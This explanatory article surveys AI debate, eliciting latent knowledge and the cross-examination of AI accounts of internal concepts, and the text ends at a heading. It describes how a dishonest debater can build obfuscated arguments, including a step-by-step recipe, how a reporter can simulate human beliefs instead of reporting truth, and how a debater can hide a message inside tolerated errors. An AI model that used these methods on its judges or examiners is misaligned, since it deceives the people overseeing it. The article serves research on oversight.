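# Obfuscated arguments and the cross-examination of AI explanations

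## Background: AI debate and the problem of translating an AI's concepts

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Researchers at OpenAI suggested it in 2018 as a way to train models. They hoped that honesty would be the easiest way for a model to win.

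People also want to question AIs about what goes on inside AIs. An *internal concept* is a pattern of activity inside a model that the model uses to represent something. AIs can now write statements in ordinary language, called *accounts* here, about what these concepts mean. The *examiner* is the person who questions the AI about an account and decides whether to accept it. Examiners usually turn to an AI because they could not have worked out the meaning alone, so they have no known answer to check the account against.

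Research on debate offers people a way to test a large argument by looking at one small piece of it. Research on "eliciting latent knowledge" is about a different problem, that an AI might tell people what they would believe anyway instead of what it has learned.

### Work that nobody can check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how a person can supervise them. In some tasks, such as labelling images, a person can do the task and a model can learn from their examples. In others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, hardly anyone could do the task, but anyone can watch an attempt and score it. In the hardest tasks a person can do neither, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle to see. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the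 examples of an AI acting in a computer-security environment and another coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

Sometimes the only obstacle is cost. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of drafting contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Lawyers could read every clause that a model writes, but nobody could afford to pay them to do it for every training example.

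Rewarding answers that look right is a poor substitute. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares it to hiring a physicist and basing their pay on how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a strong incentive to give plausible answers without doing the work to get them right.

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that people cannot yet read, provided the proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets the computer check every step. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of Lean. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed the result while mathematicians were still unable to read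 it. No comparable tool exists for checking whether a contract serves the client, or whether an internal concept means what an AI claims it means.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

In the 2018 debate game, both debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making brief statements. The judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The two should be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Training a model against a copy of itself keeps them evenly matched. An examiner questioning a single AI has no evenly matched opponent available to expose its mistakes.

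The paper's own example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Beth Barnes, in a 2021 interview with Filan, described the sort of smaller questions on which such an answer rests: which climates the traveller likes, what the flights cost, whether the passport is ready. Bob's case then looks roughly like this:

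- Bali is the better choice.
  - The climate suits the traveller.
  - The flight is affordable.
  - The traveller can get there in time.
    - The passport will arrive before departure.
      - Expedited passport service takes two weeks.

This is an *argument tree*, a claim split into subclaims that are split again until every piece is simple enough to judge directly. The claims at the bottom are its *leaves*. Alice attacks only the passport claim and leaves the climate and the fares uncontested. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks, which the judge can look up. The debate follows this one branch from top to bottom, without any discussion of the beaches, and the judge decides the whole question on the leaf where it ends.

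Checking one leaf can substitute for checking the whole tree because Alice wants to win, so she steers toward claims she thinks are false. If a capable opponent has searched Bob's case for its weakest point, and that point holds, the rest probably holds too. Barnes stressed to Filan that this inference depends on the opponent playing well. The judge learns very little from a debate in which the opponent overlooks the passport problem.

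The judge's confidence is a bad guide to when to stop the debate. Bali seemed obviously right after two statements, but then Alaska seemed obviously right after the passport objection. Under the 2018 rules, the debate continues until one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical matter, but their test was small and used no language. Two debating programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only the six pixels they chose. When the six pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose them, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The liar could pick the most convincing false digit but had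 to name it in advance. Without that requirement, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time.

The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any. The paper presents this condition as essential to debate. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

### The PSPACE result and its assumption

The theoretical case for debate draws on complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. In this argument, the human judge is replaced by a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Doubling the length might multiply the running time by four or eight. The running time of a program that has to try every combination typically grows exponentially, which is much faster. *PSPACE* is the class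 of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The running time may be exponential because the computer can reuse its memory. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The theorem of Irving and colleagues is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof treats the debate as a chain of alternating choices. Write *q* for the question, *x₀*, *x₁*, *x₂* and so on for the statements, and *H* for the judge. Alice, arguing for "yes", can force a win exactly when

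∃*x₀* ∀*x₁* ∃*x₂* … *H*(*q*, *x₀*, *x₁*, *x₂*, …) = 1.

In other words, she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts. Every PSPACE problem can be put into this form, by a standard result in complexity theory. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only problems in P. If a single AI presents a solution for the judge to check, the judge can answer problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. Adding a second debater extends the judge's reach to PSPACE, which most researchers believe is far larger than either.

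For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below 2²⁰⁰, a range of about 10⁶⁰ numbers. She also states how many lie in the lower half, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after 200 halvings only one number is left. The judge can therefore catch any false total using only subtraction and one primality test.

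To debate this way, Alice needed the true count, and Bob needed to know which half was wrong at every step. The fastest method that the 2018 paper cites takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. The theorem allows for this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. The 2018 paper presents the result as an analogy, and trained models are not expected to solve everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues objected in 2023 that the honest side may have to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues called the assumption too strong in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

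If Bob has good grounds for thinking Alice's total is wrong but can't count the primes in either half, he has to guess which half to debate next. Experiments with human debaters ran into this kind of obstacle.

The judge's time seems to be a smaller problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. If a circuit of *m* logic gates can compute the answer, reading log₂ *m* + 3 bits is enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a debater still has to find the false step before the judge can check it.

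### Arguments in words the judge doesn't know

The vacation debate ends in a fact that anyone can look up. Debates on expert subjects may end in a statement full of unfamiliar terms, but Irving and colleagues give an example where the judge can still decide who is right. Two AIs dispute a proof thousands of pages long, and their disagreement narrows to four short statements from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept three of the statements, but one debater denies the fourth. A judge who doesn't know what a "left adjoint" is can see that the fourth follows from the other three.

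That works because the inference is mechanical. The same paper concedes that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways nobody knows how to formalise, and that debates over such concepts may go badly. An AI's internal concepts are of this kind. If an AI explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of another, the judge can check that the explanation is consistent without knowing whether it is true of anything in the model.

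### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the standard treatment of this gap. ARC summed up the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and illustrated it with a diamond in a vault.

The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI relies on a *predictor*, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate these forecast videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video gets the best rating. A sequence may get a good rating because it stops thieves, but it could also get one because it replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture.

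If the predictor correctly forecasts that a rigged camera will keep showing a diamond, something in its computation must reflect the rigging. In this limited sense, it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Evidence from real models supports this idea. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from a model's internal activity without supervision.

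So the designers add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can reward its answers only in cases that people understand. During this training, a weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering it attempts is obvious.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce. They picture both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilistic links.

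The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks about where the diamond is. The translator searches the points for the diamond and reports its location as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

The *human simulator* ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It infers what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast video, and gives that as its answer.

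Here is how each would answer the question about the diamond in four cases:

| What happens | What a person sees | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steel door stops the thief | The diamond | Still there | Still there |
| The thief walks out with it | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| The thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | Gone | Gone |
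| The thief swaps in a perfect fake | A diamond | Gone | Still there |

### Why checkable cases cannot separate the two

The trainers can supply reliable answers only for the first three rows. Both reporters earn the same score on those rows, so training doesn't favor either one. More examples of the same kind don't help, because a person can label a case with confidence only when the evidence leads people to the truth, and in every such case "what is true" and "what a person would conclude" are the same answer. Human errors in the labels make the problem worse, because the simulator copies them and the translator loses points for contradicting them.

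Training might not favor the translator, even with a penalty on complexity. A translator can reuse the predictor's work and needs only a sort of dictionary, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's size depends on how people think, which stays fixed, whereas the dictionary grows with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, the simulator could be the simpler of the two. They don't claim to know which one training would find, and they reject any scheme for which they can construct a plausible failure.

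In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved versions of this argument as theorems. In their example, an AI learns to say whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict work equally well in training, but they give different answers when the AI later meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training, the method may produce a simulator, an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is a simulator.

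The first theorem proves that something is possible without estimating how likely it is. It also applies only to methods based solely on the model's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that use the model's internals.

Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants, trained by debate or something like it, to teach people enough to label harder cases. Even if the assistants are honest and the training works, this only shifts the problem to harder cases, because the bad reporter now simulates a better-informed human. It still fails on anything the predictor learned in training that people and their assistants could not discover with a similar amount of computing. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

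Another of their proposals is closer to questioning a witness. It presents the reporter with two nearly identical cases, one where the tampering is visible and one where it is hidden. If the reporter mentions tampering only where a person could have spotted it, the inconsistency shows that its answers are unreliable. Their counterexample is a reporter that has learned to make its answers look consistent across cases.

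### When the AI has no concept of a diamond

So far the predictor has contained something that corresponds to the diamond, however scattered, but the best predictive model might not. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think in terms of solid objects and fluids facing an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. They also imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual wants. They find these tidy cases useful to think about but worry far more about messy mismatches, where the AI's working parts match nothing that a person would recognise as a concept. In the language models of 2021, they already saw some structure that people could identify and a good deal that people could not.

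The theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not cover this difficulty, because they assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues end by asking what an honest answer would be when a question has no counterpart in the AI's model.

An examiner who asks about an internal concept faces the reverse of the vault problem. The diamond's owner starts with a human word and wants its value in the AI's model, whereas the examiner starts with a pattern in the model and wants human words for it. Again, an account could describe either what the pattern represents for the model or what a person would guess it represents after looking at the inputs that activate it. The two accounts will agree on inputs where the examiner can see what the pattern is responding to.

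A mismatch between human and AI concepts causes more trouble when the concept being translated is the AI's. In the vault example, the owner can open the door and see whether the diamond is there. But a pattern with no human counterpart may have no description that is both short and accurate. If the AI has to explain it anyway, it will give an approximation, and the examiner will have to decide whether human language allows a better one.

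## Questioning an AI under rules that hold it to its answers

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI staged debates between people to find out which rules would stop a skilled liar from winning. Each time they found a trick that worked, they wrote a new rule to stop it. The rule that matters most to an examiner is a form of cross-examination in which the questions go to a saved copy of the AI that has not seen how the conversation continued.

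### Physics debates with an expert liar

In the set-up Barnes and colleagues describe, two people who understood a physics problem stood in for two capable AIs. One argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge who knew less physics had to pick the right answer. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

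The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little calculation but a careful grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could get right by understanding them. A question about slinkies gave them trouble because videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could easily explain why.

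Barnes and Christiano screened online workers to find good judges, since many were inattentive or reasoned poorly (*Debate update*). They accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out anyone who might have solved the puzzles unaided. A "question-definer", who never saw the debate, settled any doubts about what a puzzle's wording meant.

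By August 2020, judges had five minutes to decide the final round, and Barnes was recruiting people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the liar against trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*).

Barnes later told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. Mostly, people played the game as cunningly as they could, and the team changed the rules when a trick succeeded. The evidence that the tricks work is therefore stronger than the evidence that the new rules stop them. One successful lie is enough to reveal a flaw in the rules, but a handful of debates without one doesn't show that the flaw has been fixed.

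### Evasion and misleading implications

At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

One reason was that debaters could evade questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions were still open. Barnes doubted that closer reading would have helped. A layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake can't tell which alleged mistake to look into.

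The team therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. Under the 2019 rules, each debater supports their side with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. The other side can concede an objection, which then becomes part of their argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the sole subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater pick that objection.

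An examiner can borrow much of this by taking one claim at a time and recording each reply as a concession or a challenge. But an examiner with a single AI lacks one advantage the judges had. The team told them to assume that one debater never lied, so they could accept any claim both debaters agreed on.

Narrowing the debate to one claim let a dishonest debater mislead judges with several true claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater had to attack one of the claims, even though none was wrong. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater could pursue that question and argue that the claims, though true, did not support the conclusion. The team also had judges compare two answers to the same question instead of deciding whether a claim was true, because some sentences, such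 as "The King of France is bald", have no clear truth value.

### Questioning a saved copy

Short claims are often ambiguous, and a liar can use that. Suppose a debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when in fact there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater offers two subclaims in support:

- There are three primes up to 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

"Between" might or might not include 5. If it does, the second subclaim is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice and the total doesn't follow. If it doesn't, 5 is counted only once, but the second subclaim is false because only 7 remains. The argument fails under either reading, but the debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the reading that protects it.

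This happened in the physics debates with the phrase "the iceberg". A debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub overflows only if the ice and the air together do, and they don't. Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters could not reliably explain this switch in meaning to a judge in the space they had.

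A liar who doesn't have to commit in advance has an advantage, as Irving and colleagues had already seen in their game with handwritten digits. Barnes's first idea was to make debaters write down every claim they would need before the debate began. That was hopeless, because nobody can foresee all the questions a large argument might raise. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to the better idea of saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement and letting the opponent question that copy later. A statement then means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it.

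In the primes debate, the opponent asks the saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy knows its own argument, but it doesn't know which part the opponent went on to attack, so it can't tell which answer is safe. It can do one of four things:

- It always says that 5 is included. The opponent then attacks the step from the two subclaims to the total, because the debater counted 5 twice.
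- It always says that 5 is left out. The opponent attacks the second subclaim, because 7 is the only prime in the range.
- It sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other. The opponent asks several times and shows the judge two answers that contradict each other.
- It avoids the question. The opponent rephrases it and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasion. The debater can then hardly rest an argument on the phrase.

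Under the 2019 rules, questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters long. The opponent could ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so it took little of the judge's time.

Keeping saved copies of a language model takes few resources. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it is enough to query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combines cross-examination with tools for looking inside a model, so a debater could also inspect its opponent as it was earlier in the debate.

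The same trick could appear in an account of an internal concept. Suppose an AI says that a pattern in a model represents "uncertainty", and cites as evidence that the pattern is active on texts full of words like "perhaps". It then predicts that strengthening the pattern will make the model less sure of its own answers. The evidence is about doubt that a writer expresses, but the prediction is about the model's own doubt. If the examiner asks for clarification in the same conversation, the AI can see which point is being challenged. A better approach is to give several fresh copies of the AI the original account, with nothing that came after it, and ask each one whose uncertainty the account is about.

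Contradictory answers do not prove dishonesty. One reader of the team's write-up noted that honest copies might well disagree about a sufficiently obscure question. Picking out the worst answer makes it easier to mistake such disagreement for dishonesty. If an honest copy gives a stray answer one time in twenty, ten attempts will produce at least one about 40% of the time. An examiner should therefore keep all the answers and look at how often they conflict.

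The debate version also assumes that the honest debater can predict what the saved copy will say, and so knows which branch to attack. Barnes and colleagues justified this by making the two debaters copies of each other. Another reader objected that two copies might work on different things, each studying its own side of the case. The reply was that the debaters would share their internal activity as well as their training. An examiner has no access to the AI's internal activity, and so has to get the answer before choosing what to attack.

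### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also argued that cross-examination makes debate more powerful in theory, extending it from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution may be exponentially long.

A computation of 2ⁿ steps may use more memory than anyone could write out during the debate. Suppose the liar gives a false final result and describes the state of the memory halfway through. If that description were exact, the honest debater could keep halving the computation, as in the prime-counting example, until a single step was left. But a short description of a huge memory fits many possible states. Some are consistent with the start of the computation and others with the claimed result, but none with both. Whichever half the honest debater attacks, the liar can claim to have meant a state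 that makes that half correct.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the liar, saved at the start, for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copy answers consistently, its answers determine one complete computation, just as if the liar had written it all out. That computation must contain a wrong step, and the honest debater steers the debate to it. A single step involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it. If the liar changes one of those bits at the last moment to make the step look right, the honest debater shows the judge the copy's different answer.

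As with the PSPACE result, this requires debaters with unlimited computing power, because the honest one has to find a single bad step among 2ⁿ. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that results of this kind guarantee that the answer is right if the model plays optimally, but not that a person could verify it. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a much more modest class in which each conclusion has a polynomial-length proof that a fast randomized program can check.

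Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem in 2023 that holds for debaters with realistic limits. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The theorem covers reasoning that a person could verify by reading all of it, given enough time.

### How people stood in for saved copies

The OpenAI team could not save copies of its human debaters, so it needed substitutes, one of which was backtracking. If a debater got an unexpected answer, the debate went back to the round where the disputed term first appeared. The opponent confirmed what they had meant, and the debate continued from there. If a debate ended without backtracking, each side must have been able to predict the other's answers, which is about as good as a commitment. The method depended on good faith, because a losing debater could have backtracked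 forever.

The other substitute was a teammate. When asked about an earlier statement, the teammate saw the debate only up to that statement and had to answer for the debater. This gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant. An examiner could similarly ask an AI to define its main terms before the questioning starts. If fresh copies received those definitions, any disagreement would be harder to excuse.

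Barnes and colleagues published an early version of the team method before testing it. In this version, a debater who suspected the opponent of changing an answer could issue a challenge by calling in their own teammate, who saw the opponent's answer next to the one from the opponent's teammate and guessed which was which. A correct guess won the whole debate. A reader noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of persuading the judge should issue a challenge, even if it suspects nothing.

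### Looping, overconfidence and dependent answers

A debater who can't win may still be able to stop the debate from finishing. In one version of the rules, a random draw decided which side chose the next branch. The dishonest debater could raise the same question every time the draw let them choose, so the debate might never reach a claim simple enough to judge.

Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy they call recursion payments, in which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If neither debater is willing to do this, the debate ends. If one is, that debater chooses, and if both are, a random draw decides. Barnes told Filan that this favours honesty because a debater who knows where the mistake is can give up score several times and win it back by exposing it, while someone attacking a sound argument keeps losing score without finding a mistake.

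Another problem was that debaters could gain by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out to be closer, the exaggerator wins 98 times out of 100. A *proper scoring rule* removes this advantage by making a debater's expected score highest when they report what they believe. The team's rule scores a debater by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave to what actually happened and the probability their opponent gave it. The exaggerator gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03, each time the claim is true and loses log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.6, each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the exaggerator would expect to gain about 2.8 and lose about 15.3.

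The last of these problems arises when answers depend on each other. Suppose a dishonest debater claims A and B, which together would prove the honest debater wrong. The honest debater is sure on other grounds that A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false, and so would naturally give each a 50% chance of being true. If those answers are treated as independent, they imply a 25% chance that both claims are true, when the honest debater is sure the chance is zero. The rules therefore require each answer to take the dishonest debater's earlier answers as given. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true.

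### A witness who never changes its story

A false account can pass all of these tests if it is consistent. The human simulator from the vault problem would do well under cross-examination because every saved copy would report what a person would conclude from the same evidence, so the copies would agree. Copies of one model also share its mistakes, so ten matching answers show that the AI has a settled view but add little evidence that the view is right.

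Accurate answers can also mislead. In one of the 2023 protocols, a debater works through a long task and states probabilities along the way, and the opponent can stop the debate to have any of them checked. The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The debater might say there is a 75% chance that human raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study, and that figure only has to be close to the truth.

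Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, proved that a debater can use this leeway to convey a hidden message. It can shift every figure slightly in a direction that depends on the message, stay within the tolerance each time, and win about as often as before. The judge's transcript carries more information about the message as the number of rounds grows. In their illustration, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

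A partial remedy is to average the errors over many recent rounds. Averaging across 100 rounds can detect a constant shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one that a single-round check can detect, though the judge has to do more checking. Similarly, an examiner who accepts each answer as close enough should check whether the small errors all point the same way.

Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to settle on one version of an argument, and the honest debater then has to find the flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build a consistent argument whose flaw neither side could find, and none of the rules prevented this.

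## How an obfuscated argument is built and why its flaw stays hidden

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran into such arguments early, and in their report on the 2019 debates they described some as too "big" for either debater to understand. A dishonest debater could make up a very large, slightly wrong argument and say that it supported their answer. If the honest debater couldn't point to the mistake, the rules treated the argument as correct. The team planned to fix this next, but in December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that they had found no fix and that the problem might seriously limit what debate can do.

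Irving and others had raised the problem in theory years earlier. The new observation was that a dishonest debater can often create it on purpose in ordinary-language debates between people, and that the resulting argument is hard to distinguish from an honest one.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

An *obfuscated argument* is one that both sides know to be wrong somewhere, but whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano describe it by three conditions, on top of both debaters knowing that the conclusion is false:

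- One or a few bad steps are enough to make the whole argument fail. Such an argument is *fragile*.
- The argument has so many steps that a search in any simple order will probably miss the bad ones.
- Neither debater knows where the bad steps are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The third condition is easy to meet when a problem can be solved in two ways. Suppose a ball slides on frictionless ice at the end of a string that winds itself around a post. The ball does not speed up as the string gets shorter, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion and so does no work on it. If a dishonest debater presents several thousand steps about forces and angles that conclude the ball speeds up, the honest debater knows from the short argument that the long one must contain a mistake, but does not know where.

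Barnes and Christiano think experts are often in this position. A physicist may be justified in being 90% confident in an answer but unable to write down an argument, in reasonable time, that a layperson could check step by step. The physicist has compact concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of long experience.

Barnes gave Filan a similar example, in which a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. In a debate, the model could claim a specific success rate for the rule on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either claim. But neither model would remember how the rule did on particular examples. Models also learn their internal concepts from data, so an honest AI may be unable to justify a correct account in steps an examiner could follow.

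### The recipe

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building these arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
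4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

If the answer is false, then either the subclaim is false or it doesn't imply the answer. An opponent who thought the subclaim was almost certainly false would attack it, while one who thought it was almost certainly true would attack the step from the subclaim to the answer. An opponent who thought the subclaim was 50% likely to be true would have no reason to prefer either target.

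Cross-examination fails to expose the flaw because the debater who follows this recipe doesn't know where it is either. With no such knowledge to hide, saved copies of the debater can explain what every term means and never contradict each other.

### A version in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also work through a case in which the opponent can do no better than guess. Let F be a false claim. The expression A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

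- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these prove F, so one of them has to be false. If A is false, it is claim 1, and if A is true, it is claim 2. The debater then defends claim 1 using another 50% statement, B, and claim 2 using a third, C. That gives four leaves:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first two leaves prove claim 1 and the last two prove claim 2, so the argument is valid throughout. If A, B and C are independent of each other, these four cases are equally likely:

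| Case | Leaf 1.1 | Leaf 1.2 | Leaf 2.1 | Leaf 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | True | True | **False** | True |
| A true, C false | True | True | True | **False** |
| A false, B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | **False** | True | True |

In the bottom row, for example, B ⇒ A is true because B is false. Leaf 1.2 is then false, because it is an implication from something true to A, which is false. Each case contains exactly one false leaf, so each leaf has a 1/4 chance of being the false one.

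The debater can split any leaf in the same way. To defend a claim X, they choose a statement Y that is 50% likely to be true and argue for Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both of these are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on Y. Each new level therefore doubles the number of leaves without adding a second false one. A tree of depth *d* has 2ᵈ leaves, and each has a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of being false. At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves, each about 99.9% likely to be true. An opponent who follows one branch down and guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf.

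The scoring rule from the physics debates hardly helps. Suppose the honest debater says that a leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, while the dishonest one says 1 in 10,000. The honest debater's expected advantage is about 0.002 points, compared with about 0.12 in the earlier example of 98% against 99.99%. That advantage comes entirely from the rare debates that reach the false leaf. In all the others, the dishonest debater scores slightly higher.

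The construction is vulnerable to an opponent who knows the right fact at each level of the tree. An opponent who knows whether A is true knows which half of the tree to attack, and at depth 10, ten such facts are enough to find the false leaf. The dishonest debater therefore needs statements whose truth the opponent can't determine, and finding them may be the hard part in practice.

### Factoring a 617-digit number

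Some statements about prime numbers are of this kind. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to recover such primes from their product. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a fast test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. They then prove in two steps that the test never calls a prime number non-prime, first showing that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies this result. The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. They choose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to be on either side.

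The honest debater knows that at least one of those two claims is false but can't say which. Someone who could always tell which half of a range contained a factor could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that one of its two steps is wrong but that they can't tell which.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay on the theory of debate, cuts the range into many intervals instead of two. It points out that at most two of the claims "there is no factor in this interval" can be false, so the opponent has to check all of them, while the dishonest debater can write the list with almost no effort. The original question was easy, since a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the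 general pattern, in which the dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard subclaims.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring an enormous number. The proof is therefore probably sound if nobody finds a mistake in it, but the judge learns almost nothing when nobody finds a factor. One reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. The problem gets harder when the honest argument is also long, and Barnes and Christiano note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

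The example also depends on how well people can factor numbers. *RSA-896* (Weis, September 2026) gives both prime factors of a smaller, 896-bit challenge number, which Weis factored with help from the AI model Claude. Anyone can now use those factors to refute the same trick about RSA-896. That was still the public factoring record on 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*, which estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor. Whether an argument is obfuscated therefore depends on what the people and AIs examining it can work out. Better tools may turn an obfuscated argument into an ordinary wrong one, but a more capable AI could also look for harder subclaims.

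### Physics trees, dishonest and honest

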